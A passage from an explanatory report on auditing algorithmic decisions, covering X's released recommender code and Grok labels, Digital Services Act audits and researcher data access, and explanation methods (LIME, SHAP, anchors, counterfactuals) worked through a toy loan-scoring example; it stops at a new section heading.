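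Bekavac and Mayer found 13 of these dead ends, where code that the current pipeline reaches depends on something outside the release. The dead ends include Navi and an alternative ranking model, the 30 ranking weights, the switches that turn components on and off, the definitions of Grok's labels and the source of the evergreen table. Ten of the 13 fall into Classes III and IV.

X's use of Grok makes the problem worse. In 2023 the platform relied on classifiers it had trained to detect specific kinds of abuse, and outsiders could see their design but not their weights. The 2025 code can attach 13 Grok features to each post, including ones for spam, violence and "slop". These features feed into four filters, the ranking model and a factor that adjusts scores. The Grok layer is off by default, and the release does not show whether X has turned it on. The release also does not define "slop"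 or "low quality".

A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer point to leaked files from Muse, Meta's AI agent, in which a "safety blocklist" included the websites of the *New York Times* and the BBC.

Even if X published Grok's prompts and weights, an auditor would still need the stored labels, because a language model may label the same post differently the next time it runs. X stores one label per post and bases each decision on that fixed value.

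The code was more informative about what had changed. The 2023 version multiplied the scores of authors with blue checkmarks by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who didn't. The 2025 version no longer runs those multipliers and instead passes the checkmark to the ranking model as one input among many. An auditor can explain how the two versions differ, which is a kind of global contrastive explanation, but can't tell whether a checkmark now raises a post's score. Bekavac and Mayer suggest finding out by asking X for the scores of matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off, the same experiment as resubmitting Alice's application with a new postcode.

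All of this describes the released code, and outsiders can't confirm that X runs it. In January 2026, X published a rewritten system in a separate repository, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

X released its code voluntarily. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to submit to several kinds of scrutiny. The DSA would not cover Alice's lender.

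Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. This description is a global non-contrastive explanation. Where users can choose between ways of ranking content, the platform must let them change their choice. Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that does not depend on profiling.

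Under Article 37, these companies must undergo an independent audit every year. The auditors report on whether the company meets its obligations and recommend remedies. Their reports go to the European Commission, which can take enforcement action. The companies choose and pay the auditors. The Commission's audit rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but set no threshold for sufficiency.

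Under Article 40, regulators can require a platform to explain the design and logic of its recommender system, and approved researchers can request data that is not public. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14*, this data can include people's recommendation histories and internal documentation. Article 40 does not mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that rules out a request for code.

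### How auditors tested recommender systems

Auditors working under Article 37 can inspect systems and interview staff, which might help them produce better explanations than outsiders can. Solarova and colleagues read four reports from the first round of audits, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. All four audits had to establish whether users' choices really controlled their recommendations.

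At YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings influenced the system's main parameters. This is a sensible contrastive test, but the auditors gave no figure for the size of the influence. Recommendations can change from one visit to the next even when the settings stay the same, so a convincing test would also measure that variation.

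For Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that users could find the option and change it easily. The option could pass this check even if it had no effect. The two reports were nearly identical, even though the platforms are different.

KPMG was more cautious about TikTok. It said it could not determine whether the options had worked properly throughout the audit period, because it did not have enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems. TikTok received a negative conclusion, while the other platforms received positive ones based on evidence that Solarova and colleagues consider comparably thin. A reader who compared only the conclusions might think TikTok's controls were worse, but the auditors may have demanded different amounts of proof.

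Solarova and colleagues trace these weaknesses to methods the firms inherited from financial auditing. Auditors check that a control exists and works on the day they look, which is reasonable for an accounting ledger but less so for a system that keeps learning from its users. But the researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

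More recent audits have at least contradicted the companies. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the auditor FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for not verifying ages across its site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. They add that readers can't tell from the reports as a whole whether the companies are keeping users safe.

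### Researchers are still waiting for data

Under Article 40, researchers can apply directly to a platform for data that is already public, such as posts. For other data they must apply to a national regulator, often Ireland's, because many platforms have their European headquarters there. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) gives logs of what users saw and records of moderation as examples of what researchers could request.

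The conditions exclude many auditors. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, says applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks in the EU. They must also show they need the data and can keep it secure, and must publish their results free of charge. A consultant hired by a campaign group to investigate one platform would probably not qualify.

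The route to non-public data opened in October 2025. According to a Commission official quoted in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026), researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 and none had obtained access. The Irish regulator might have expected more requests, since 103 researchers had told it in a September 2025 survey that they planned to apply within a year, as Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next* reports. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) presents one team's reflections on a rejection.

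*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026), which contains notes on a lecture by the social scientist Katrin Weller, reports that regulators had still not approved any requests by 16 September 2026. Regulators go through several rounds with applicants before they consider approving a request, and a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each one.

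Access to public data has also been disputed. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly over researchers' access to data. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access* explains that, under the decision, a platform can't reject applicants for public data just because they lack an institutional affiliation.

Approval would not give researchers everything in the table above. Logs of what users saw are recorded outputs, so researchers could look for patterns in them but could not change one feature and see how the output changes. They would have to run that test on the live platform or persuade X to run it.

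### What outside tests can add

Auditors who test a system from outside don't have to rely on the company's description of it, and they test the system as it runs, including weights and switches that are missing from published code. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) mentions an audit which found that Amazon's recommendations favoured the company's own products over comparable ones. On X, researchers who created artificial accounts before the 2024 US presidential election found that the default timelines leaned right. Bekavac and Mayer say that studies like this establish that a problem exists, while code can help locate its source, and they recommend combining the two.

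Solarova and colleagues want regulators to use artificial accounts more. They admit that such accounts take a lot of technical work, behave less naturally than people and have produced results that other researchers struggle to replicate. Their example is a test of the DSA's ban on profiling-based advertising to minors. Researchers would create accounts for users aged 14 to 17 and others for users aged 18 to 25, give both groups the same mix of interests, and run them for up to an hour a day over 20 days. If the minors' accounts did not see significantly fewer advertisements related to their interests than the adults' accounts did, the researchers would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

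This conclusion doesn't follow. A small study can easily find no significant difference even when a real one exists, so a platform could fail the test because the researchers created too few accounts. A platform could also pass by showing minors less profiling-based advertising than adults and still break the law, since the DSA bans such advertising to minors altogether.

Using adults as the foil can help explain why minors see fewer personalised advertisements than adults, if they do, but it can't show whether the platform profiles minors at all. To test that, the researchers could compare accounts of minors of the same age with different interests, such as gaming and fitness. Both groups would have to watch the same videos during the test, because an advertiser can match an advertisement to a video without knowing anything about the viewer. If the advertisements differed more between the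 two groups than between accounts with identical histories, the accounts' past behaviour would be the likely reason.

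## Explaining one decision without a foil

Suppose the lender gives its auditor query access, meaning that she gets a score for every application she submits. Her simplest question about a single case is why Alice scored 1.5, without naming any other score. The two most widely used methods for answering this, LIME and SHAP, produce a feature attribution, a set of numbers measuring how much each feature contributed to the output. A third method, anchors, produces a rule.

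### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave almost like a simple linear formula near one input. To find such a formula for Alice, the auditor would:

1. Create thousands of variants of her application by changing her income, debt and postcode at random.
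2. Submit each variant and record its score.
3. Weight each variant by how closely it resembles Alice.
4. Fit a linear surrogate to the scores, so that errors on the most similar variants count most.
5. Read the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation.

The surrogate g minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all variants z, where f(z) is the system's output. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and Alice, and σ sets how fast the weight shrinks with distance. LIME also limits the number of features in g to keep the explanation short.

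Explaining a single decision can expose a bad model quickly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

The lender's score is already linear, so LIME would recover its coefficients of 2, −3 and −2. If the lender returned only "approve" or "refuse", the coefficients would depend on the kernel width σ. With a very small σ, nearly all the weight would fall on applicants almost identical to Alice. The lender refuses them too, so every coefficient would be close to zero. A larger σ would give weight to some approved applicants and produce a different explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose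 in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) lists σ among the choices that change LIME's explanations, although it cites work on setting σ in a principled way.

Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a system is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear surrogate that is faithful to it. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled variants and showing the user the result.

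### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP adapts a method that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players, and the difference between the system's output for one input and its average output as the winnings.

The calculation starts from the average and puts in Alice's real values one at a time, recording how much the output moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so the method averages over every possible order. For a system with n features, the contribution of feature i is

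φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the average output when the features in S have Alice's values and the others take values from a baseline population. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

To see why order matters, suppose the system outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the baseline is a single approved applicant who earns 50,000 euros, owes 15,000 and lives in an unlisted postcode. If we give this applicant Alice's income, the score falls to 3.5 and the lender still approves. If we then add Alice's postcode, the score falls to 1.5 and the lender refuses, so the postcode accounts for the whole change in the decision. In the reverse order, income accounts for it. SHAP therefore gives income and postcode −0.5 each, and gives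 debt 0 because the two applicants owe the same amount.

Lundberg and Lee justify this averaging with a proof. They consider all explanations that add up one number per feature, and show that only Shapley values have three properties:

- The contributions and the baseline output add up to the actual output.
- A missing feature contributes nothing.
- If the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, its contribution does not fall.

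LIME's usual settings can violate the first or the last of these.

### Alice's attribution

Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut for linear models with independent features, which is to multiply each coefficient by the difference between the person's value and the average value. Suppose the lender's applicants have an average income of 4.5 and an average debt of 1, and 30% of them live in listed postcodes. Their average score is 9 − 3 − 0.6 = 5.4. Alice's contributions are:

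- Income: 2 × (4 − 4.5) = −1
- Debt: −3 × (1.5 − 1) = −1.5
- Postcode: −2 × (1 − 0.3) = −1.4

Starting from 5.4, these take her down to her score of 1.5.

With an unlisted postcode, Alice would have scored 2 points more and got the loan. But a reader of the SHAP attribution could easily conclude that debt was the main reason for the refusal, because it has the largest number. The reader might even conclude that the postcode could not have been decisive, because giving back its 1.4 points would raise Alice's score only to 2.9, below the pass mark of 3. The figure is 1.4 rather than 2 because SHAP compares her with an average postcode value of 0.3, which no real applicant has. The calculation doesn't use the pass mark, so the attribution can't show which changes would have reversed the decision.

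### The comparison hidden in the baseline

The auditor could have chosen a different baseline. Because the features are independent, people in listed and unlisted postcodes have the same average income and debt, which makes the contributions easy to recompute:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Debt | Postcode | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 5.4 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.4 | 1.5 |
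| Applicants in listed postcodes | 4 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Applicants in unlisted postcodes | 6 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Bob | 3 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Carol | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Someone with no income or debt, in an unlisted postcode | 0 | +8 | −4.5 | −2 | 1.5 |

Every row is a correct Shapley attribution of the same score by the same model. The postcode is the largest factor in some rows and contributes nothing in others. The lender could therefore hide its use of postcodes by choosing the baseline, just as it could by choosing the foil. In a toy example with two population groups, Bordt and colleagues moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other by switching the baseline from one group to everyone.

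Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* that a SHAP value calculated against a fixed population is the average of many comparisons with individuals. Alice's −1.4 is the average of 0 for the 30% of applicants in listed postcodes and −2 for the other 70%. An average can hide large contributions in the individual comparisons. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day was the largest factor in over 60% of the comparisons for one prediction, but its average contribution was tiny because the positive and negative values mostly cancelled out.

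Merrick and Taly examined a model, trained on data from the loan company Lending Club, that had rejected a high-income borrower. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 to the predicted risk. When they used only accepted applicants, the contributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. They conclude that people should choose the comparison group first, as part of the question, instead of leaving it as a software setting.

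This makes it doubtful that attribution is really non-contrastive. Even the statement that Alice's income added 8 points, her debt took off 4.5 and her postcode took off 2 is a comparison with someone who has nothing (the last row of the table). But SHAP's foil isn't the one Alice would have in mind. With the whole population as the baseline, SHAP explains why she scored 1.5 rather than 5.4, while she wants to know why the lender refused her rather than approving her. It seems fair to classify attribution as non-contrastive in what it tells the reader, since it names no alternative decision, provided the auditor always states the baseline.

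In *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*, Rathi (2019) tries to add a foil to SHAP explanations. To answer "why P, not Q?", his method lists the features with positive SHAP values for P and those with negative values for Q. This could help with a system that sorts flowers into three species, but it adds nothing for a lender with two outcomes, because any feature that raises the probability of refusal lowers the probability of approval by the same amount.

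### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Anchors* (2018) addresses a weakness in their earlier method, LIME, whose explanations don't indicate which other cases they apply to. An anchor is a rule that fits the case being explained, and other cases that fit the rule almost always get the same output. It is similar to a sufficient reason but allows some exceptions.

The precision of a rule A is the share of sampled inputs fitting A that receive the same output as the original case. Ribeiro and colleagues require at least 95%. The rule's coverage is the share of all sampled inputs that fit A. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It directs its queries to the candidate rules that are hardest to tell apart and keeps the ten best at each stage. It returns the rule with the widest coverage among those that meet the precision requirement with sufficient confidence.

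In one of their anchors, a model trained on Lending Club data predicts a bad loan for anyone with a credit score of 649 or less. Another anchor, for a model predicting whether released prisoners would be rearrested, included being male and black among its conditions. That would be a serious finding if anyone used the model for bail decisions.

An anchor can also leave out the factor an auditor is looking for. Suppose that of 1,000 past applicants, 200 earned at most 40,000 euros and owed at least 15,000, and the lender refused 194 of those 200. "Income at most 40,000 and debt at least 15,000" is then an anchor for Alice's refusal, with a precision of 97% and a coverage of 20%. The six exceptions, who include Carol, must all live in unlisted postcodes, because nobody in a listed postcode who fits the rule can score more than 1.5. Adding "listed postcode" would raise the precision to 100% but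 cut the coverage to 6%, so the search would select the rule without postcodes.

Anchors helped people predict what a model would do. In a study with 26 students, those who saw one anchor for a model that predicts incomes were right every time they answered, while those who saw one LIME explanation were right 68% of the time. But students answered in only 43% of cases with the anchor, compared with 89% with LIME. After a second explanation, LIME users were slightly more accurate on that model, at 90% compared with 87%.

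Anchors work less well for cases near the decision boundary. One such prediction needed a rule with nine conditions, including country, race and occupation, and a rule that long covers hardly anyone else. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the method has to divide continuous features such as income into bands, and may find no rule if the required precision is too high.

### What an explanation costs

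All three methods need many model calls to explain one output. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the defaults as 500 additional calls for each SHAP explanation and 5,000 for each LIME explanation. If the lender made 100,000 decisions a year, explaining all of them would take 50 million calls with SHAP or 500 million with LIME. An auditor limited to 10,000 calls a day could explain 20 decisions with SHAP or two with LIME.

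This hardly matters when the model is fast and there is no such limit. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees in less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by an image classifier took about ten minutes. Rawal and colleagues tested SHAP on a language model that predicts the outcomes of Indian court appeals, and each explanation took 22 minutes on average without a graphics processor. Their method, Rule of Thumb, needs no additional calls.

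SHAP can also need far more than 500 calls. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026) used up to 1,024 sets of features per explanation and filled in each set's missing values from 100 people, for a total of up to about 100,000 model evaluations. Producing 9,000 explanations for a credit model took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

Attribution takes much less computation with a copy of the model. TreeSHAP, for example, uses the structure of a decision-tree model instead of sampling. For neural networks, some methods work backwards from the output to the inputs. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports an average of 6.7 milliseconds for one of these methods, compared with about 1.7 seconds for LIME.

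### Applicants who could not exist

LIME and SHAP often test a system on combinations of values that would never occur. If a lender recorded both age and length of credit history, SHAP might mix two people's records and test the model on a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The training data contains no one like this, so the model's output could be almost anything. A dishonest company could train its model to behave differently on such inputs. When Rawal and colleagues repeated an attack of this kind in ten experiments, SHAP and LIME identified the sensitive feature the model really used in no more than 5% of cases, with one exception.

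Sampling only realistic combinations avoids unrealistic inputs, but it can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal company whose model recommends every man and no women. Half of the applicants are men who are good at lifting, 40% are men who are not, and 10% are women who are not. For a man who lifts well, the version of SHAP that keeps combinations realistic gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, because all the good lifters are men and knowing that someone lifts well is enough to predict a recommendation. The version that mixes values freely gives 0.10 to being male and nothing to lifting. The second answer is clearly better for an auditor who wants to know what a model uses, despite the unrealistic inputs.

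The choice doesn't affect every method equally. The network-intrusion study compared ordinary LIME and SHAP with versions that respect the technical rules of network traffic, and measured how well each method's scores matched the effect of setting features to their average values. For neural networks, the average correlation for SHAP barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62, while LIME's fell from 0.28 to −0.07.

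### Different answers from one method

LIME and many versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so running them twice on the same decision can produce different explanations. In the worst credit setting that Hwang and colleagues examined in detail, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of SHAP runs on the same model and applicant. A better way of choosing the comparison sample reduced this to 32%. Summarising the population as a few typical people made the runs agree much more closely, but the top features they agreed on often differed from those that the full population gave.

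Ribeiro and colleagues argued in 2016 that LIME's weighting makes it fairly robust to sampling noise, and some results support this. In the network-intrusion study, repeated runs of LIME picked exactly the same top features in six of 12 settings. Hwang and colleagues themselves found that on two smaller datasets, one of them on German credit, the leading feature stayed first in 96% to 97% of runs. Shapley values are not inherently unstable either. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) points out that SHAP always gives the same explanation for a given logistic regression, a simple model that needs no sampling.

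An auditor can therefore measure this instability and often reduce it. Merrick and Taly calculate confidence intervals for this purpose. With a sample of 100 comparisons, the hour of the day contributed −10 to the bicycle prediction, but the interval ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0 and 5.1.

### Different answers from different methods

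More sampling does not make different methods agree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. *XALIGN* (2026), whose case studies include German credit data, found that TreeSHAP, sampled SHAP and LIME sometimes disagree even about whether a value raises or lowers the prediction.

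Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which method is correct. Each method's definition of importance depends on its assumptions, such as the baseline and the meaning of a missing feature, so two methods that disagree may be measuring different things. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but Bordt and colleagues argue that having several defensible methods is also a problem, because a bank in dispute with a customer can pick whichever one suits it. They think these explanations are useful when everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers debug their own model, but not when the parties have opposing interests.

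Some critics object to Shapley values even when everyone agrees on the settings. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that fixing the mathematical problems with Shapley values introduces complications, such as the need for causal reasoning. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature irrelevant if it appears in no minimal rule that guarantees the output, and proves that irrelevant features can receive larger Shapley values than relevant ones.

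Something similar can happen at Alice's lender. Dan earns 10,000 euros and owes 50,000. The lender would refuse him at that income whatever his debt and postcode, while a high enough income can make up for any debt. His debt is therefore irrelevant to his refusal in the critics' sense. But his SHAP values, measured against the average applicant, are −12 for debt and −7 for income. Both findings are correct, because his debt lowered his score more than his income did, but paying it off would not have got him the loan.

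## Explaining one decision against an alternative

To learn what would have got Dan the loan, an auditor has to look for a counterfactual, in this case a changed version of his application that the lender would approve.

### Searching for the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned this search into an optimisation problem. Developers train a model by holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's weights until its errors are small. The search holds the weights fixed and adjusts one person's data until the output reaches a target:

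arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ the changed one, f the system's output, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises changing the application. In practice, the auditor's software would:

1. Start from a random x′.
2. Adjust x′ until the total stops falling.
3. Increase λ and repeat until the output is close enough to the target.
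4. Run the search again from other starting points and keep the nearest result.

For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical gap between a person's value and the median:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Dividing each feature's change by its median absolute deviation (MAD) prevents the choice of units from affecting which case is nearest. If an amount is given in thousands of euros instead of tens of thousands, the change and the MAD both grow tenfold, so their ratio stays the same.

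Suppose the MAD is 10,000 euros for income and 5,000 for debt. Raising Alice's score by one point then adds 0.5 to the distance through income and about 0.67 through debt, so the search changes only income. It approaches an increase of 7,500 euros but always stops slightly short. With λ = 1 it stops at a score of 2.75, and with λ = 100 at 2.9975, and the lender would refuse both. The auditor should round the answer up and submit it to check that it is accepted.

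Postcodes need separate treatment because a postcode is either listed or not. Wachter and colleagues handle yes-or-no features by running the search once with each value and keeping the closer result. But if only 30% of applicants live in listed postcodes, the MAD of that feature is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Someone therefore has to decide how much a change of postcode adds to the distance. If it adds 1, the search still selects the extra income, which adds 0.75, but if it adds only 0.25, the search selects the change of postcode instead.

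The choice of distance also affected the results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. They searched for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the search returned meaningless values for race, such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned an earlier grade average of 8.4 for a student whose real average was 2.7. The MAD-weighted distance produced readable results. For example, one black student would have had an average prediction if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam.

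### Asking for several answers at once

A single counterfactual may be useless to the person who receives it. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for a set of them. Their method, DiCE, looks for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ that minimise

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

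The first two terms again penalise a wrong outcome and a large change. The last rewards differences between the counterfactuals. It is the determinant of the matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + distance between cᵢ and cⱼ). For two counterfactuals, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + distance)², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if their distance is 1.

DiCE also replaces the squared penalty, which is as large for overshooting the target as for falling short by the same amount. When the original search changes Alice's postcode to an unlisted one, her score rises to 3.5, and the squared penalty would then lead the search to cut her income by about 2,500 euros to return the score to 3. DiCE's penalty falls to zero once the output is safely past the threshold.

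Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, bail and two kinds of credit. Nearly all its counterfactuals received the desired outcome. When they asked for ten counterfactuals per person on the bail data, most of those from the next best method were duplicates or did not receive the desired outcome. Making the sets more diverse also moved the counterfactuals further from the original person.

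They also tried to estimate how much a reader could learn from the examples. They gave a very simple classifier the original case and at most ten counterfactuals, and had it predict the model's decisions for similar people. It did about as well as LIME, which used 5,000 samples. This is encouraging, but the test involved no human readers, who might draw different conclusions from ten examples.

Both searches, as published, use the model's gradients, so the auditor would need a copy of the model. With only query access, she would have to search by trial and error.

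### What is present and what is missing

*Explanations based on the missing* (Dhurandhar et al., 2018) divides an explanation into features that must be present and features that must be absent. For example, a doctor may diagnose flu rather than pneumonia because a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever but no chills or sputum. A "pertinent positive" is the smallest set of present features that is enough for the output. A "pertinent negative" is the smallest addition that would change the output, so its absence helps explain the result. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz et al., 2026) notes that the method uses an autoencoder to check whether a changed input is plausible. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress and rebuild typical inputs, and it tends to rebuild unusual ones badly.

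A pertinent positive resembles a sufficient reason, but the method sets the remaining features to an "empty" value instead of trying every possible value. This works well for a picture with a blank background but is awkward for Alice's application. If zero counts as empty for all three features, the lender would refuse an empty application, so no feature needs to be present to explain her refusal. The search for a pertinent negative can only add to the application, so it could find the missing 7,500 euros of income but not the debt or the postcode, which would have to be taken away. If the lender had recorded unlisted postcodes as 1 and listed ones as 0, the same search could have found the postcode.

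### What makes a counterfactual good

Researchers commonly judge counterfactuals by five criteria:

| Criterion | Meaning | A change for Alice that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The changed input gets the desired outcome | An income of 45,000 euros, which gives a score of only 2.5 |
| Proximity | The change is small | An income of 200,000 euros |
| Sparsity | Few features change | 3,000 euros more income and 3,000 euros less debt, when one change would do |
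| Plausibility | The changed input resembles real cases | A postcode value of 0.25, which gives a score of exactly 3 |
| Actionability | The person could make the change | An unlisted postcode, if she can't move |

Validity is the only criterion that every counterfactual must meet, since a change that doesn't alter the lender's decision doesn't explain it. The other criteria often conflict, and none of the 14 methods that Furman and colleagues compared was best on all of them.

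Plausibility matters most for systems with many inputs. Wachter and colleagues point out that the mathematics used to find counterfactuals also produces adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a classifier's label. These are valid counterfactuals and very close to the original, but they would be a poor explanation of why a program labelled an image a bee rather than a fly.

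An audit should not require counterfactuals to be actionable, even though this requirement improves advice. DiCE lets the user list features that the search must not change. In one of Mothilal and colleagues' examples, a defendant refused bail would have received it if they had been Caucasian, or if the charge had been a misdemeanour instead of a felony. Mothilal and colleagues expect that in practice an expert or the user would mark such features as unchangeable. This would spare a defendant some useless advice, but it would also hide a sign of racial bias. An auditor should therefore leave protected features free to change, or test them directly.

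### Alice's three counterfactuals

Alice's refusal has three simple counterfactuals:

| Change | New score | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| 7,500 euros more income | 3 | Advice |
| 5,000 euros less debt | 3 | Advice, or contesting an error in her record |
| An unlisted postcode | 3.5 | Detecting discrimination |

All three are correct, and the auditor can confirm each with one test application, but they are useful for different things. Wachter and colleagues give three purposes for an explanation: understanding a decision, contesting it and changing one's behaviour to get a better one. If Alice's debt really is 15,000 euros, the second counterfactual gives her a target. If the lender has counted a loan of 5,000 euros that she has already repaid, the same counterfactual shows that correcting the record would get her approved.

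Alice can do little about her postcode, but it is the feature that should worry the lender. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, by Amgoud and Cooper, describes a kind of counterfactual called a "sceptical necessary reason", which is a set of values that would change the decision if replaced with any others. Among Alice's features, only the postcode qualifies by itself. A lower income or a larger debt would leave the decision unchanged, but the only alternative to a listed postcode is an unlisted one, which would change it.

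A true explanation that mentions only Alice's debt gives her no reason to complain about the lender's use of postcodes. If the lender told her only about her postcode, she might complain to a regulator but never learn that paying off a third of her debt would have been enough. Offering several counterfactuals reduces this problem, but someone still has to choose which ones to include.

Wachter and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. Alice's debt counterfactual leaves her postcode unchanged, even though her postcode led to the refusal of her loan. If the nearest counterfactual does change someone's race, the decision depended on race, because the search penalises every change and would have avoided an unnecessary one. Wachter and colleagues add that large-scale statistical analysis is probably better for finding systematic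 bias than explanations of individual decisions. Even proof that a protected feature influenced a decision doesn't settle whether the decision was illegal, since the law may allow a justification.

### Changing a form and changing a life

A counterfactual describes what the system would do with a different application. To use it as recourse, a person has to act, and one action can change several features. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of advice to get a higher degree and become younger. One counterfactual they generated for a model that predicts incomes included getting married. They think the model had learned a correlation between marriage and income from its training data. The model would predict a higher income if the person were married, but that doesn't mean getting married would raise their income.

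Alice could run into the same difficulty with her income. Suppose she has to borrow 5,000 euros for every extra 10,000 she earns a year, perhaps to buy a car to reach a better job. Each extra 10,000 euros of income would then add 2 points to her score, but the loan would take off 1.5, so she would need 30,000 euros more income instead of 7,500. If she had to borrow 7,000 euros for each extra 10,000, earning more would lower her score.

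In Amgoud and Cooper's axioms, a counterfactual has "weak validity" if its new values change the outcome when everything else about the person stays the same, and "strong validity" if they change the outcome whatever the person's other features are. An income of 47,500 euros has only weak validity for Alice, because it works only if her debt doesn't grow. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always return an answer while also guaranteeing strong validity and using only values that the person doesn't already have.

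Mothilal and colleagues handle some of these cases by filtering out counterfactuals that break known causal rules. Causal models offer a more complete solution. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) compares DiCE, which changes the inputs of a trained model, with Judea Pearl's method, which traces the effects of a change through a causal model of the world.

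Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out causal models. They argue that such models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and that people can use counterfactuals without them to check for errors in their data. This seems right for contesting a decision, because correcting a wrong debt figure has no effect on Alice's income, but it is less convincing for advice. In one of their examples, a woman's predicted diabetes risk would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. She can't set her insulin level directly, and a diet or drug that changed it might also change her weight or glucose level.

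An auditor doesn't need a causal model to find out whether the lender uses postcodes. The right test is to change the postcode and nothing else. But this test would miss an indirect effect. If people from listed postcodes earn less because of where they grew up, the lender could stop using postcodes and still refuse these applicants more often than others because of their lower incomes.

### Advice can expire

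Mothilal and colleagues assume that the model stays the same, but it may change before Alice has repaid 5,000 euros. Suppose repaying takes her two years, and the lender raises its pass mark from 3 to 3.2 in the meantime. She would follow the advice exactly and score 3, and the lender would refuse her again.

The nearest counterfactuals are especially fragile because they lie on the boundary between refusal and approval. Repaying 7,000 euros would bring Alice to 3.6, which would still be enough if the pass mark changed slightly, but it would cost her 2,000 euros more. Furman and colleagues mention a software library, RobustX, for testing whether counterfactuals remain valid when the model or the data changes. Only the lender can remove the uncertainty entirely, by promising to apply the old rule to anyone who follows its advice within a stated period. An auditor should at least record the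 model version and date beside each counterfactual.

### When a language model supplies its own counterfactual

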